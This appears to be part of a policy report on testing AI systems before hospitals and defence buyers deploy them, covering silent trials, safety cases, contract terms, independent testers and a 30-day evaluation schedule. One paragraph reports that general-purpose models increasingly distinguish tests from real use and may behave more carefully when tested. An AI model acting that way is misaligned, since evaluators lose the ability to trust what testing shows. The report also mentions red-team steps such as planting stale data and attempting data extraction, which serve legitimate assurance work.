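Whether a silent trial fits into 30 days depends on how often the event occurs. The nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham trial had about 430 sepsis cases a month by the definition used for US quality reports, enough to estimate the share of them the model catches to within about five percentage points. The two smallest hospitals, with three or four cases a month between them, could find a broken data feed in that time but could not measure the model's accuracy.

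A silent trial takes little extra work for a hospital that is going to connect the system to its live records anyway. The main drawbacks are the time spent comparing outputs with outcomes and the benefit patients miss during the trial. A military headquarters could run a targeting aid in the same way, alongside its existing process, with a few outdated records planted among the targets. A silent trial would not suit the turbine model, because nobody can judge its advice without following it.

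In a limited release, a small group uses the system for real work under a rule that sets how many errors will end the trial. This can reveal problems that a silent trial misses, such as nurses ignoring alarms. For example, a buyer might accept one serious error in 100 outputs, check the first 500 and stop at the tenth error. A system with the acceptable error rate would be stopped about 3 per cent of the time. A system with three times that rate would be stopped more than 90 per cent of the time, but one with twice the rate would pass the check nearly half the time.

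Checking 500 outputs takes about 42 hours at five minutes each. This work is necessary because a buyer who waits for complaints will count only the errors that users noticed. The buyer may also ignore its own rule once people depend on the tool. The sepsis model at Michigan went on triggering alerts for three years after researchers published its faults. An official outside the programme should therefore have the power to stop the release, and the old way of working should remain available. Even with these safeguards, errors reach real people, so a limited release is a bad way to test irreversible decisions.

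### Safety cases in British defence

A safety case requires a buyer to write down why it believes a system is safe. For a tool that summarises field reports, the main claim might be that it is safe to use for planning deliveries at one headquarters. To support that claim, the buyer needs evidence that serious errors are rare, that the reports reach the tool on time, that staff notice a wrong figure, and that they can work without the tool if it fails.

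Writing a safety case can expose a gap that no accuracy test would find. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. A safety case for Maven would have had to include a claim such as "someone or something checks that each record is current", and a reviewer could have asked for the evidence.

Britain's armed forces already use safety cases for other equipment. Under defence safety rules from the UK Ministry of Defence (2026), projects that require safety case reports time them to match the points at which officials approve the next stage of a purchase. A missing report is much easier to notice then than after deployment. The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a separate directive on AI. Its cover note calls for adoption "at pace", as Hegseth does, but gives equal importance to assuring staff, Parliament and the public that adoption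 is safe and responsible. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the directive covers quality, safety, security and assurance as well as ethics. Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in Defence* notes that it applies to digital systems as well as robots and autonomous vehicles, so it covers office chatbots as well as weapons.

AI makes the argument harder to complete. An engineer can usually trace each piece of ordinary software back to a detailed requirement and check that it does what the requirement says, but a trained model has no pieces that can be checked this way. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that this may create risks that are difficult to quantify in a safety case. It says it cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the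 rest of the system to contain the AI's errors. The sample sizes for very rare failures suggest the same conclusion.

A team can realistically write a first safety case within a month for a narrow use, but probably not for a platform like Maven that does dozens of jobs. The work also takes skilled people, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) include the remark that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must cover training, skills and technical assurance. Safety cases usually fail because the team that wants the system writes a persuasive document and nobody with the power to reject it reads it closely. England's health service has this weakness because hospitals both write and examine their own safety cases.

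### Contract terms and waivers

Buyers can easily add contract terms before signing, while several vendors still want the business. After signing, the vendor can charge for new terms or refuse them. The terms below would have helped in most of the purchases in earlier sections. The time periods in them are suggestions.

| Term | What the buyer gets | Loophole to close |
|---|---|---|
| Tester access | The buyer's chosen testers can run the exact version on sale and publish what they find | The vendor offers an ordinary account with a low limit on use |
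| Logs | A year of inputs, outputs and version numbers | The log leaves out the version, so nobody can tell which model made an error |
| Notice of model changes | 14 days' warning of any change that could alter outputs | The vendor calls the change "minor" |
| Retesting | The old version stays in use until the new one passes | The vendor withdraws the old version |
| Incident reports | News within 72 hours of a serious error at any customer | The contract covers only security breaches |
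| Suspension | The buyer can stop using the system, and stop paying, without a penalty | The buyer has no other way to do the work |

GSA has drafted a clause for AI contracts that would give the government the right to evaluate systems, including for truthfulness and safety. The clause would also require incident reports, but FedScoop describes these as covering security incidents, so repeated wrong answers might not count. In defence, Nguyen and Horowitz offer the most hopeful reading of NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum. Nguyen writes that it makes assurance "a term of the contract", with termination as the final sanction, and expects the government to build its own ways to check systems, including a test range. The threat of termination is credible only if the buyer has another vendor ready, so the memorandum's order to bring in several vendors at once could also help testers.

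A small hospital cannot negotiate all this with Microsoft, but it could use a standard clause that a large buyer has already negotiated. The cities' habit of "piggybacking" on other governments' contracts would then become an advantage.

Some purchases will still go ahead without a required test, and sometimes they should. A published waiver should record each such decision and name the system, the requirement, the reason, the official who signed and the date it lapses, perhaps after 90 days. For a secret system, the buyer could publish a short notice and keep the details in a classified annex, as Congress already requires when the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons policy. Writing a waiver takes an hour or two. It does not find any errors, but someone has to decide again when it expires, which the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board does not have to do. To keep renewals from becoming automatic,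 a more senior official should have to sign the second waiver.

### Who could do the testing

The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre at NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has had access that few other outsiders get. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could see what the models were capable of, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed for testing in classified settings.

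A month later the White House stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said officials ordered the halt while they implemented a new executive order. Officials also made the centre take down the May announcement. The centre kept testing internally, which may help federal agencies but does not help a private hospital or power company.

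The centre's position has weakened further since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and was allocated $10 million a year. Some observers think closer ties to the president could give it more influence and money. But the White House has also ordered agencies to deploy the best models "without delay", so closer ties would make it harder for the centre to publish embarrassing results about those models.

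NIST, the centre's parent body, still publishes work on methods. On 24 November it released a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is super intelligence, the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability people gain from using it.) A hospital can use a published method, but it would have to find its own testers.

Political pressure on NIST predates 2026. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the report. Sources told Wired that NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former employee said such studies had been very difficult to release under Biden too. Still, the exercise shows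 that a prepared team can find many weaknesses in two days.

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, according to the Associated Press. It is therefore better able to run large tests of frontier models. But an English hospital could not learn from a test of a model how often an AI scribe built on it mistranscribes drug names, and the Pentagon is unlikely to let another government's testers onto its classified networks.

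The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory test secret systems. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The proposal concerns the executive order of June 2026, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified standard for models' cyber abilities and decides which models meet it. The order asks developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners. If testers could also check reliability in that time, the Pentagon would have results before its own 30 days began.

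These centres are independent of vendors but less independent of the Pentagon, which funds them. One centre on the federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses, lost much of its testing work in Hegseth's 2025 cuts. Private testing firms depend more on vendors. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted independent evaluators, but their companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. A firm without security clearances is also unlikely to get them within a month, so a defence buyer would need a cleared firm under contract in advance.

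### Audits of developers are not tests of products

Two measures from 2026 will bring more outsiders into AI companies, and a vendor may offer the results as evidence that its product is safe. One is a law Illinois passed in July, which Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) calls the first in the US to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay an outside auditor to check each year that they comply.

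The audit's scope is narrow because the law sets a high bar for catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the definition as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have caused the harm in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. An AI scribe that records the wrong drug for thousands of patients would not qualify, because each error is a separate incident. A strike like the one on the school in Minab would kill enough people, but it would probably fall outside the definition because officers would have approved it.

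The Illinois law could still help buyers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the law's disclosure and audit rules will change vendor contracts and buyers' checks. A buyer can ask for the published audit summary, which would show whether the developer follows its own safety plan, but not whether the product works on a hospital ward.

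The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agrees to use internal controls to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check those controls. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees the arrangement. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. A buyer might therefore be unable to compare two companies that both passed an audit.

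The administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises under the one-page AI Responsibility Accord. The Super Intelligence Force it set up in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Objections to testing first

Delaying deployment sometimes causes deaths, and the number can be estimated. In an invented example, a hospital plans to use a ward alarm for three years. There is a 90 per cent chance that the alarm prevents one death a month, and a 10 per cent chance that it misses so many patients that relying on it causes a death every two months. Waiting a month to test it leads to 0.85 more deaths on average. If the test would expose a bad alarm, and nobody would otherwise have noticed, testing prevents 1.75 deaths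 on average over the remaining 35 months, so the hospital should test first. But if staff would have noticed within six months anyway, testing prevents only 0.25 deaths on average, and the hospital should buy first.

The answer therefore depends on how quickly a buyer would discover harm without a test. The cases in earlier sections suggest that buyers often discover it slowly. The VA's error reports had no category for AI, and the Michigan results came about three years after Epic released its model. Testing may also add no delay. For example, the Pentagon's security approvals can take long enough for a buyer to test accuracy in the meantime.

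A test goes out of date when the vendor updates the model, but most of the work is in collecting the cases and agreeing on what counts as an error, which the buyer does only once. Repeating the 299-case test after every monthly update would take about 300 hours of review a year. The buyer should replace some of the cases each time so that the vendor cannot tune the model to them. The buyer also needs notice of updates to know when to repeat the test.

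**Models may behave differently when tested.** This is a serious problem for general-purpose models, but a much smaller one for a sepsis score or an image detector. The *International AI Safety Report* found that general-purpose models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model is more careful during a test, the test cases no longer represent real ones, and the sample-size calculation fails however many cases the tester adds. Silent trials help because the model receives the same live data in the same format as it would in use. Testers can also send cases through ordinary accounts and compare the error rate in the test with the rate in logs from the limited release. A large gap would be a warning, but a small one would not prove that the model behaves well in rare situations.

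**Evaluators can be captured.** The Federation of American Scientists argues in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors whom the companies choose. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors under the White House accord. This is a good question, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter accreditation. The history of the Commerce Department's centre shows that a government can capture an evaluator too. To reduce company influence, several buyers could pay for tests jointly and choose the tester themselves. To reduce government influence, they could agree on a publication date before testing begins and require a signed, public reason for missing it. These measures would make interference easier to see, though they would not make a tester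 fully independent.

### A 30-day schedule for one purchase

Suppose a military supply headquarters wants a newly released language model to summarise the 50 reports it receives each day on fuel, ammunition and broken vehicles. A serious error is a wrong quantity, unit or place, or an omitted shortage. The headquarters will accept the model if fewer than 1 in 100 summaries contain a serious error, because staff confirm large deliveries with the unit before sending them.

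Before the release, the headquarters has to collect 628 past reports from many units and months, agree with a cleared research centre on what counts as an error, and draft the contract terms. The centre keeps the reports hidden from the vendor.

| Days | Work | Who does it | Result that stops the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Install a fixed version on an isolated network and sign the trial terms; start the security review, which runs alongside | Headquarters and vendor | The vendor refuses access, logs or notice of changes |
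| 4–6 | Summarise the 628 hidden reports and check the results | Research centre | Three or more serious errors |
| 7–8 | Plant outdated and contradictory reports; try to extract restricted data | Research centre | The model repeats outdated figures and nothing else would catch them, or it reveals restricted data |
| 9–18 | Silent trial on 500 live reports, compared with the staff's own summaries | Headquarters; research centre checks both sets | More serious errors than the staff make, or a data feed that is often late |
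| 19–28 | Limited release to ten staff, with a check of all 500 summaries | Headquarters | The tenth serious error |
| 29 | Review the safety case, the test results and the security decision | An official outside the programme | A claim without evidence, or no security approval |
| 30 | Begin use for supply reports only | Headquarters | – |

At five minutes per summary, the checking takes about 177 hours, or less than five weeks' work for one person. This excludes preparation and the two days of planted reports. If the security review is not finished by day 29, deployment is delayed until it is, unless the official signs a waiver with a stated reason and an expiry date.

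Passing would not justify using the model for intelligence reports or targeting, since none of the cases came from that work. To support a claim of fewer than 1 serious error per 1,000 summaries, staff would have to check every summary for another two months and find no serious error in 2,995 of them. If the vendor releases an update before then, the count starts again. The headquarters keeps the old version until the new one has passed a fresh set of 628 reports, which takes about 52 hours to check.
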